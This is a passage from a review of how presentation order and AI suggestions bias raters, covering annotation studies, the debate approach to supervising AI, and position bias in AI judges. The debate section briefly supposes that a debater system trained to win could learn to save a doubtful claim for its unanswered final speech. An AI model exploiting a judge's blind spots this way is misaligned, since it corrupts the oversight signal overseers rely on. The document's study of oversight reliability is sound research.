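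Inconsistent raters also gave lower harm scores, by 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. But the consistent group's scores may be higher because it includes more people who rate nearly everything close to 100, which leaves them little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

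Ghafouri and colleagues tested only repetition over time and changes of wording. They propose an order-consistency test, which checks whether a preference changes when the order does, but they don't run it, so none of these results measure order effects. The results still matter for position bias because a rater with a weak preference has a small d. At d = 0.1, a position bonus of 0.4 makes the worse response more likely to win when it comes first.

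Ghafouri and colleagues reject the objection that better noise models would solve the problem. Researchers can already extend the Bradley–Terry model with terms for individual raters and items, and could add terms for other patterns they find in the inconsistencies. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. A label from someone with no opinion should be left out, while one that depends on the wording calls for a better question, and a single noise model would treat both the same way. They add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that tend to go in one direction.

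For position bias, the objection is stronger than their reply allows. The term b describes errors that favour one position, and a project can estimate b if it varies the order of the responses and records that order. But even after correcting for b, the model gives d = 0 for a pair that splits 50–50, whether all the raters were indifferent or half strongly preferred each response. Swapping the pair and letting raters answer "no preference" would help to tell these cases apart.

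## Does an AI summary, suggestion or critique shown first anchor the rater?

Many rating tools show the material alongside an AI system's view of it, such as a pre-filled label, a summary of a long answer, or a critique listing the answer's faults. This help can make raters more accurate, but if they see it before they have formed an opinion, it can also steer their labels in at least three ways.

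An AI's view shown first can act as an anchor, a starting value that the rater moves away from only if it seems clearly wrong. It can also narrow what the rater checks. If a critique mentions two factual errors, the rater will probably look at those two sentences and may miss a third error elsewhere. Finally, a rater who sees a plausible label and still has forty tasks to do may simply accept it without looking further.

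### Anchoring or justified trust?

A rater who agrees with an AI system may be right to do so. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowdworkers to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. The crowdworkers were right 75% of the time when they worked alone, and an AI fact-checker was right 88% of the time, so a rater who copied all the AI's labels would have been more accurate than most of them.

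The invented example below uses those two accuracies for 100 sentences and shows how many labels each rater gets right.

| Rater | AI right (88 sentences) | AI wrong (12 sentences) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 66 | 9 | 75 |
| Copies the AI | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Checks the AI's view | 86 | 6 | 92 |

Raters who copy the AI's suggestions and raters who check them give almost the same labels unless the AI is wrong, so researchers can't tell anchoring from sensible trust in a study that contains only good suggestions.

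Even a careful rater will accept some wrong suggestions, because some errors can't be detected. Varying when the suggestion appears is a stricter test of anchoring, because a rater who weighs it properly should reach the same label whether they see it before or after reading the material.

Jain and colleagues examined the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 61% of these, compared with 71% for a majority vote of unaided raters. The team tried ten forms of assistance. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its label, confidence and explanation. Search results and quotations alone helped them when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. But as raters improved with practice, the quotations stopped helping and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate. The team varied what raters saw but not when they saw it, so this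 over-reliance is not evidence of an order effect.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) also included bad advice. One version of the AI listed treatment plans to avoid. When the list included a good plan, the share of participants choosing the listed plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. This shift was not significantly different from the shift after good advice, but six cases are too few to show that participants couldn't tell good advice from bad.

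### What pre-filled labels do

The problem predates chatbots, because linguists who label the grammar of large collections of sentences have long saved time by having software produce a first draft for people to correct. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested this practice in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* with five trained students and 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student wrote the labels from scratch, a second corrected those labels, a third corrected a draft by the program Turbo, and a fourth corrected a draft by another program, RBG. The students making corrections didn't know whether a person or a program had written the draft.

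Berzak and colleagues then scored the programs' original output against each corrected version. The score is the share of words that a program linked to the right word with the right grammatical relation.

| Program | Score against corrected human draft | Score against its own corrected draft | Score against the other program's corrected draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
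| RBG | 82.1% | 87.9% | 84.9% |

The programs scored equally well against the human standard, but each scored 6 to 7 points higher when the standard came from its own draft. A developer who evaluated a model this way would overestimate it and rank it above equally good rivals.

The remaining student compared the finished versions without knowing their origin, and preferred the one that started from a person's draft in 57% to 64% of disagreements. That figure was 74% to 85% for labels that only one program had suggested and a student had approved, but 52% to 58% when both programs had suggested the same label. The programs' drafts therefore did the most harm where one program made a mistake that the other didn't. However, because both versions started from a draft, the experiment compares two sources of anchoring and doesn't test the effect of having a draft at all.

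Suggestions can have an even larger effect when the task is subjective. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label quotes from community conversations. In the main task, workers chose from 20 themes related to health and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without assistance, the crowd's labels included 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested. When workers could see its suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the tool displayed the suggestions.

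The suggestions raised GPT-4's score against the crowd's labels from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, although GPT-4's answers were the same. They also changed people's apparent reasons for getting vaccinated. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotes to 19. Full agreement among the five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the tool highlighted the suggested labels in advance, so a quality check based on agreement would favour the labels that GPT-4 had influenced.

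These results don't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse. Interpretive themes have no answer key, and GPT-4 may have pointed out some that workers had overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which studies inferring facts about speakers from what they say, a model identified "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker may be vegetarian after people had missed it. Schroeder and colleagues also didn't vary when the suggestions appeared. Everyone who got suggestions saw them below the quote or already highlighted, so the experiment shows that suggestions influence raters but not that there is an order effect.

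In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the miscopied numbers and 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. Many participants may have checked only that the number came from the right cell. But definition errors are also harder to spot, and nobody did the task without suggestions, so it's unclear how much the suggestions contributed to the misses.

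Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer. This fits the idea that a suggestion gives people a reason to stop looking, since accepting it took less work. These participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy didn't fall.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether a first impression of the AI would last. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Which set participants saw made no meaningful difference to how well they judged the next seven. Their general attitude to AI, which a survey had measured a week earlier for some of them, mattered more. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more of its errors.

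Pre-filled labels don't consistently save time, which is the usual argument for them. Schroeder's workers took longer with suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per quote instead of 54, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found little time saved in labelling the meaning of sentences, and people changed most of the drafts they kept. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), by contrast, two people took about 50% longer to label the emotions in 40 texts when the model's labels were hidden. They also agreed with each other slightly less, and the project went back to showing the labels. The lower agreement isn't a good reason to show them, because shared suggestions can raise agreement without improving the labels.

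### Before or after the rater's own judgement

To find an order effect, researchers need to show the same AI output at different points in the task. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes an AI-first workflow, in which people see the AI's recommendation and decide whether to accept it, from a human-first workflow, in which they make a provisional decision before seeing it.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two workflows among 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's output.

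The AI flagged any finding it rated at least 60% likely, so a finding at 61% got a flag and one at 59% did not, though the two were almost equally likely. Radiologists in the AI-first group reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, a gap of 28 points. In the human-first group, the figures were 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points. The human-first group rarely changed its diagnoses after seeing the flags, so most of its gap probably reflects what was visible in the X-rays. The 13-point difference between the two gaps is a reasonable estimate of how much more the flags influenced radiologists who saw them from the start.

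After seeing the AI's view, the human-first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The belief-adjustment model would usually predict a recency effect here, but the AI's view had less influence when it came last, perhaps because the radiologists felt committed to the diagnoses they had recorded. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, so recording a diagnosis first didn't slow the radiologists down.

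Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied cognitive forcing, which means designing tasks so that people have to think before relying on the AI. In their experiment, 199 crowdworkers saw photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. These three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first is better than a delay.

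In the first study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, then discussed each question with a chatbot and could change their answer. The researchers had collected the chatbot's answers beforehand, and three of the four were right. Everyone answered before the conversation, so the study has no group that talked to the chatbot first.

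| Study | When people saw the AI's view | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | With the X-ray | 96% | 62% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | After a provisional diagnosis | 94% | 66% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Never | about 40% | 49% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Immediately | about 72% | 8% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | With a forcing design | about 67% | 27% |
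| Recchia and colleagues | After a first answer | about 82% | about 38% |

The figures for the radiologists cover only findings on which experts usually agree. The figures for Buçinca's participants when the AI was right are calculated from their overall accuracy and their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Seeing the AI's view first improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Taken at face value, the radiologists' figures mean the AI-first workflow is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. For the meal task, immediate display would be more accurate than forcing if the AI were right more than about 79% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the radiologists' 4-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the 19-point difference in the meal task is statistically significant. Even with forcing, people did far worse on the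 cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide for a project that employs raters to catch an AI's mistakes, because a label copied from the AI adds no information even when it is correct. Only the last column shows whether raters would catch an error.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer may not protect novices enough from its influence, and may make experts too reluctant to use its advice. In Recchia's study, the average probability that participants gave to the chatbot's answer rose from 53% to 81% after the conversation. Their first answers had been right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to defend them. *From Evidence to Decision* reports that experts who judge first are less likely to use AI advice, even when the AI is more accurate than they are.

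Other timing results are weak or mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which predicting first slightly improved accuracy, and an earlier experiment by Fogliato's group that found no difference. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people making medical decisions could answer before a delayed recommendation appeared. They did so in about a third of cases, but may have chosen the easier ones.

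In Recchia's second study, 106 freelancers answered up to 48 questions each. For each question, they gave a probability at the start, another after reading GPT-4's answer and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people trusted the whole answer more whenever they found support for any of its claims. If so, seeing the AI's answer first affected how they interpreted the evidence they found later.

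Another explanation is that a question that misled GPT-4 may also mislead people searching the web. Testing this would require a group that did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer. Ten people did the research without AI and were right 73% of the time, about the same as the main groups. But that sample is too small to be conclusive, and similar overall accuracy could hide the possibility that seeing GPT-4's answer lowered accuracy when it was wrong and raised it when it was right.

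None of these experiments varied when raters saw a critique. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's critique-writing model CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than the model alone. The closest evidence on one-sided arguments comes from Recchia's first study, where half of the participants read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the chatbot's own answer than the other participants did and were right more often when that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

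### Summaries, and the order of the facts inside them

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) randomly varied whether 278 people saw an AI summary of product reviews before or after four actual reviews. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale at the start and again after each source. The summary moved their attitude about 0.89 points in its direction when it came first and 0.39 points when it came second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchors judgement and that only reviews can displace the anchor.

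However, these figures measure how much the rating changed after each source, not how much the summary affected the final rating. Suppose people's final ratings depend only on the reviews. A summary shown first would still move their rating, because they would have little else to go on, and the reviews would then move it back. If the summary came last, the rating would not change. The summary would therefore seem far more influential when shown first, even though the final ratings were the same in both orders.

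The published results suggest that something like this happened. Averaged over both orders, reviews moved ratings 0.67 points further when they contradicted the summary than when they agreed with it. People who read the reviews first didn't yet know what the summary said, so the difference must come from those who read the reviews second, for whom it would be about 1.34 points. Half of that, 0.67, is the average amount by which the reviews undid the summary's effect. That leaves a lasting effect of about 0.22 points for a summary shown first, compared with 0.39 for one shown last. This rough calculation gives no sign of primacy in the final ratings. The early shift would still matter if a rater chose a label after reading only the summary.

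In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues, some with an AI summary at the top and others with it in the middle, then measured their attitudes. Summaries at the top moved attitudes 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations further toward the summary's stance than summaries in the middle. Placement had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The small effect on attitudes may not come from order, because some people may not have read as far as the middle of the page.

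No experiment appears to have rearranged the facts within an AI summary and measured the effect on raters' labels. The nearest evidence concerns the order of whole documents. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes a study by Lau and Coiera of people searching for health information. Document order affected the searchers' judgements when they used a standard interface, but not with one that rearranged the documents to counteract the effect.

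When a rater reads a short, simple summary and then gives a single label, the belief-adjustment model would predict primacy, so a summary that opens with an answer's strengths should raise its score. To test this, researchers would need summaries whose sentences make sense in any order. Many real summaries can't be reordered because some sentences depend on the ones before them, such as those that begin with "however".

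## In a debate between AI systems, does the first or the last speaker have the advantage?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue before a human judge who couldn't work out the answer alone. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best way to win is to argue for the truth, and the judge only has to recognise a good refutation.

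If judges favour the first or last speaker, training partly rewards a system for its place in the debate, and a false answer may win because of when its defender spoke. Human judges chose the first speaker more often in one experiment, and an AI judge chose the second more often in another, but both results have possible explanations other than speaking order.

### Who gets to answer whom

Most of these experiments have three rounds, and each side gives one speech per round. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's latest speech before replying. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write their speeches for a round without seeing each other's, and the researchers then decide which one the judge reads first.

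| Speech | What the writer has read in a sequential debate | What the writer has read in a simultaneous debate |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, first speaker | Nothing | Nothing |
| Round 1, second speaker | The first speaker's opening | Nothing |
| Round 2, first speaker | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| Round 2, second speaker | Round 1 and the first speaker's new speech | Round 1 |
| Round 3, first speaker | Rounds 1 and 2 | Rounds 1 and 2 |
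| Round 3, second speaker | Rounds 1 and 2 and the first speaker's closing | Rounds 1 and 2 |

In the sequential format, the second speaker can answer all three of the opponent's speeches, while the first speaker can answer only two. Because the final speech goes unanswered, a system trained to win as the second speaker might learn to save a doubtful claim for the end. In the simultaneous format, each side can answer two speeches, and both closing speeches go unanswered.

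The second speaker in a sequential debate could win more often for two reasons. The judge might give more weight to whatever came last, which would be an order effect. Or the second speaker's arguments might be better because they answer more of the other side's case.

Researchers can measure the effect of reading position separately in simultaneous debates, because they can show the same speeches in both orders. Suppose the side shown second wins 54% of simultaneous debates and 60% of sequential ones. Reading position would then explain about 4 of the 10 points above 50% in sequential debates, and the extra chance to reply would explain the other 6. Sequential debates alone can't separate the two effects, because swapping the speeches would put replies before the arguments they answer.

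### Human judges and the first speaker

The largest human result comes from the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, which used 68 debates based on four stories. They were testing whether rhetorical tricks could sway a judge, and speaking order was not among their hypotheses. In 64 of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, faulty logic or a technique they called anchoring. The other four debates, one per story, used none of these tricks.

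Each side first retold the story using facts that suited it, then made its accusation, then gave a rebuttal. Judges never saw the original story. They could reopen earlier speeches, and they earned an extra 50 cents for choosing the side that accused the real culprit.

| Debates | Judges | Accuracy when the true side spoke first | Accuracy when the true side spoke second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 369 | 63% | 41% |
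| Unmanipulated only | 72 | 75% | 32% |

Overall, judges were right about 51% of the time, barely better than chance, and they chose the first speaker in 61% of cases. Under the reward-model formula with a bonus for position, if the stories were equally difficult, speaking first would add about 0.45 to a side's score, more than five times the roughly 0.08 that being right would add.

Liu and colleagues also report that the manipulated side won 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. That side spoke first in half of these debates and second in the other half, so any lead for the first speaker, whatever its cause, raises the first figure and lowers the second. The difference between them is therefore not separate evidence of an order effect.

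The anchoring result isn't evidence about speaking order either, because the experiment varied whether a debater kept returning to an early point, not when that point first appeared. The side using anchoring chose a point from its opening and repeatedly returned to it in its accusation and rebuttal. Both first and second speakers used anchoring, and the opening speeches were the same with or without it. Anchoring raised a side's share of the verdicts by an estimated 9.2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.4 to 20.4, so the effect could be zero. The other three tricks had similar estimates, and only the combined effect of all four, 8.6 points, was statistically significant.

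The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Judges who had judged or taken part in debates before were no more accurate, and those who knew detective stories well did worse than those who didn't (42% against 58%). That last difference was only just statistically significant, and it was one of several comparisons. These figures combine both speaking orders, so they can't show whether order affects confident or experienced judges less.

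### Speaking order or story?

Liu and colleagues had the true side speak first in two of their four stories and second in the other two. They say this balance allowed them to estimate the effect of speaking order "without confounding", but the order never changed within a story. If the two stories in which the true side spoke first happened to be easier, the results would look just like a first-speaker advantage.

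The table compares the four stories. The accuracy figures cover the 242 judges whose written explanations the team analysed. The readers' lean comes from votes on 5-Minute Mystery, a website where people read the full stories. It is the percentage of votes that called the culprit guilty, minus the percentage that called the innocent suspect in the debate guilty. The last column shows how many of six language models chose the true side in the unmanipulated debate.

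| Story | True side spoke | Human judges right | Readers' lean towards the culprit | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 49 points | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 4 points | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 64 points | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 18 points | 3 of 6 |

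Human judges did best on the two stories in which the true side spoke first. If order had no effect and the team had picked those two stories at random, this would still happen one time in six. The two stories with the true side second were 22 points apart, which is as large as the order effect. The reported significance level (p < .001) was calculated as if the 369 verdicts were independent evidence about order, but there were only four stories. The gap in the unmanipulated debates, 75% against 32%, is based on just two transcripts per order.

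The judges' explanations suggest that the stories differed in ways that mattered. The 56 people who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else, and all but three of the 56 had judged one of the stories with the true side first. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the culprit's high heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. Judges of that story who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the rest, many of whom suspected an innocent colonel because his suit had large pockets.

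The last two columns of the table suggest the opposite. Readers of the full stories leaned most strongly towards the culprit in *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* and least strongly in *The Diamond Necklace*. The AI judges were right in 8 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke second, but in only 5 of 12 when it spoke first. If these results measure difficulty fairly, differences in difficulty between the stories can't explain the human results, and a real first-speaker advantage becomes more likely. But the readers saw the whole story, while the judges saw only two partisan versions of it. The AI judges may also have had their own order bias.

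A crossed design would separate the two explanations by showing every story in both orders and randomly assigning each story's judges to one order. This would be easy with the existing debates, because the researchers could swap the two speeches in each round without making the debate incoherent. The language model wrote each accusation without seeing the opponent's, and each rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the opponent's case instead of its actual wording.

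That experiment could help separate the explanations. If speaking order caused the whole 22-point gap, putting the true side first in *The Missing Briefcase* would raise accuracy from 29% to about 50%, and putting it second in *Our Quarterback Is Missing* would lower accuracy from 72% to about 51%. If the stories caused the gap, neither figure would change.

About 370 judges would be enough to measure the average order effect in these four stories to within roughly 10 points either way. Testing whether the effect holds more generally would require many more stories. No analysis of the existing data can settle the question, because nobody judged any of the stories in the opposite order.

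### An AI judge and the second speaker

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found an advantage for the second speaker. Four language models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Every model debated every other, and each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged the debates.

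The team ran both formats. In the sequential one, each pairing produced 290 debates, and the second speaker won significantly more than half of them in five of the six pairings. Significance required at least 162 wins, or 56%. The exception was the most one-sided pairing, GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, in which GPT-o3 won 76% of the time. When one debater is that much stronger, speaking order can change fewer outcomes.

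Carro and colleagues describe this as a bias in the judge. But the second speaker also had the extra chance to reply, so the judge might have been responding to better arguments. Without a correct answer to compare the verdicts with, we can't tell whether the second speaker's extra wins were mistakes.

The way the debaters chose sides could also have produced the result. The first speaker always picked a side, and the second had to take the other. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's own view. In one example, the model thought people should do their duty, and the judge was described as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched sides to suit such a judge. However, the actual judge was not given this personality and was only told to be objective.

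The first speaker may therefore often have defended the less convincing side. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their original view. The judge also had strong preferences. Across the 12 sequential debates on each question, the judge gave the same answer 86% of the time on average, regardless of which models were debating.

The second speaker can win more often even when speaking second gives no advantage, if it defends the judge's preferred answer more often. Suppose the judge chooses its preferred answer 86% of the time in either order, and the second speaker defends that answer in 60% of debates. The second speaker then wins 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 57% of the time, which would differ significantly from 50% with 290 debates.

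Carro and colleagues say their procedure rules out this kind of imbalance because each model argued both sides and opened at least once. That makes the comparison between models fairer, but the comparison between speaking positions is still unfair because the first speaker always chose the side. For instance, if both models chose the same side when they opened, each would argue both sides, but the first speaker would defend that side in both debates. Assigning sides at random would solve the problem.

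The simultaneous debates avoided an advantage from speaking order by having both models argue each side and showing the judge the speeches in both orders. Comparing how often the side shown second won in each format would help separate the effect of reading position from that of the chance to reply, but the team reports the judge's preference for the second speaker only for the sequential format.

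### Why the two results differ

The second speaker's extra chance to reply may explain part of the difference. In the moral debates, the second speaker could answer everything the first speaker had said. In the detective debates, the rebuttals didn't respond to the opponent's actual words, so the second speaker gained no such chance. Those debates were in effect simultaneous, with judges always reading the two sides in the same order.

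The type of judge may matter too. The six AI judges and 72 of the people in the detective experiment read the same transcripts of four unmanipulated debates, in the same order. People chose the first speaker in 51 of 72 verdicts (71%), while the AI judges did so in 9 of 24 (38%). Differences between the stories can't easily explain this gap, but people and models may have disagreed about the evidence. Twenty-four verdicts from six models are also too few to establish that AI judges generally prefer the second speaker.

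The judges also began with different amounts of information. People in the detective experiment knew nothing about the crime until the first speaker described it. That account may have given them a starting belief, which the second speaker then had to argue against while discussing much of the same material. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the dilemma and both possible answers before it read any arguments.

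The belief-adjustment model predicts that the last speaker has the advantage in debates like these. The moral debates fit this prediction, although the model is a theory of human judgement. The detective debates don't fit, unless six speeches totalling roughly 600 to 800 words count as a simple task, for which the model predicts an advantage for the first speaker.

Taking turns should weaken the recency effect, because each side speaks both early and late. Suppose a judge starts undecided, and each speech moves the judge's belief halfway towards certainty for the speaker's side. After three speeches per side, the final belief differs by 33 percentage points depending on who goes first. If each side instead gave all three speeches in one block, as in some of the mock-jury experiments, the difference would be 77 points.

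### Results from debates with balanced order

Other debate experiments have tried to prevent speaking order from favouring the true answer. Balancing the order makes the average result fairer, but order still affects individual verdicts. If the whole gap in the detective experiment were due to order, judges would choose the true side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Randomizing the order would give an average of 52%, so training on those verdicts would reward the truth only slightly more than half the time.

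*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used skilled human debaters as stand-ins for future AI systems. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a long science fiction story and argued over the answer to a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story that software had verified.

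The researchers randomly decided which debater, A or B, would defend the correct answer. Both wrote their openings simultaneously, but in later rounds A always spoke first and B last. The 2025 paper by Carro and colleagues lists this experiment among the simultaneous ones, which is accurate only for the openings.

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the time in consultancy, a comparison format in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Because sides were assigned at random, B's last word should have helped the true and false answers about equally often. The 84% average also limits how much speaking order could have lowered accuracy. If the true side spoke first in half of the debates, accuracy was at least 68% in either order, since accuracy in the other half couldn't exceed 100%.

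Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, and some stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after the openings, before either side could reply to the other. In another 8%, they stopped immediately after changing their minds, before the debaters could respond to the judge's new reasoning. A judge who can stop at any time can therefore give one side an unanswered last word even if the format doesn't.

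According to Carro and colleagues, two experiments from 2024 used simultaneous debates and swapped the order of the speeches. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues) found that when the judge and debaters had the same information, debate didn't consistently do better than asking the judge directly, so balancing the order was evidently not enough to make debate useful.

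Carro and colleagues avoided sequential debates in their 2026 experiment because of their earlier result. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about science and technology, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. In each round, both copies wrote speeches of up to 100 words simultaneously. The team prepared 200 versions, with each debate in both orders.

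The 507 participants were divided among five conditions. The best-known result comes from the 92 people who answered a question, read a debate on their own, and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. If people saw the two versions of each debate about equally often, speaking order is unlikely to explain the improvement.

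The size of the improvement is less certain. These 92 people began with accuracy well below 50%, perhaps by chance, which left more room to improve. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Across all 324, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 people changing to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. This gain of about 10 percentage points is smaller than the 16 in the original group but is based on many more people.

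Accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 51% to 49%, but only 80 people were in that condition. The change in accuracy was about 13 points higher with debate than with consultancy (95% confidence interval roughly −3 to 28). The experiment is therefore good evidence that people became more accurate after reading a debate, but weaker evidence that having two opposing speakers was the reason.

Confidence predicted accuracy better here than in the detective experiment. Among people who had read a debate on the question they then answered, 61% answered correctly overall, but 74% did among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Neither experiment shows whether choosing only confident judges would reduce an order effect.

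Carro and colleagues also balanced order when several AI judges discussed a debate, presenting their comments in one order in the first round and in reverse in the second. Every judge therefore had the same average position, but this makes their influence equal only if influence rises or falls steadily from the first comment to the last. If the earliest and latest comments both have extra influence, as Benjamin's review of belief updating suggests, a judge who speaks first in one round and last in the next benefits in both rounds. The team also shuffled the positions of judges with correct and incorrect beliefs, so this advantage should even out over many debates.

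Speaking order can't explain most of the difference between the 84% accuracy in the student debates and the 59% in the science debates, since both experiments tried to balance it. A more likely explanation is that judges in the student debates could question both sides and read verified quotations, while judges in the science debates had only short speeches and couldn't check claims or ask for evidence.

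## Can AI judges replace human raters and avoid order effects?

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. It costs far less than a human rater, and it can compare two responses in both orders with no memory of its first verdict. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* explains that Anthropic already uses AI-generated preferences to train its Claude models. If these judges showed no order effects, a project could avoid the problem by switching to them.

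Some recent AI judges nearly avoid order effects on some tasks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges on pairs of responses shown in both orders and measured how far the first response's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. Frontier and reasoning models generally did better than small ones, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 still had gaps of at least 5 points. As with human raters, a gap near zero can result from opposite order effects that cancel out.

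### A favoured place that changes

Yin and colleagues found a pattern that could produce this kind of cancellation. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, which of two wall colours suited a child's room. Three of the models also compared CVs. When both options were good, the models tended to choose the first, and when both were poor, they tended to choose the second.

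The direction of the position effect seems to depend on how strongly a model prefers the options. GPT-4o-mini preferred blue tones to pastels in English, but the reverse in Hebrew. The effect switched too, with blues having an advantage when placed first in English and pastels in Hebrew.

Any correction that uses one position bonus, b, for each judge can miss a bias that varies with answer quality. Suppose the true bonus is +0.4 for pairs of good answers and −0.4 for pairs of poor ones. If both kinds are equally common and the answers in each pair are evenly matched, the first answer wins half the time and the estimated b is zero, even though position affects every verdict.

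The position a judge favours also varies between tasks. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping them changed its verdict on 329 pairs, and in 273 of these it chose whichever summary came second both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second position even more strongly, choosing it both times in 794 pairs and the first position both times in only one. How a prompt is written can also change the strength of the preference. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Gemma 4 almost always favoured earlier material, but five times as strongly with some prompts as with others.

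In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) measured how often position can decide an AI judge's verdict by reanalysing 27 runs from January 2025 that recorded which position the model chose. The runs came from a study in which a team led by Laurito asked five models, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, to choose between a description written by a person and one written by a model. The descriptions covered products, research papers and films, and each pair appeared in both orders. In the median run, the model chose the same position in both orders for 40% of items, which means it chose a different description each time. The share ranged from 8% to 84% across runs. GPT-3.5 chose the first description 11% of the time in one run, while Llama 3.1 70B chose it 92% of the time in another.

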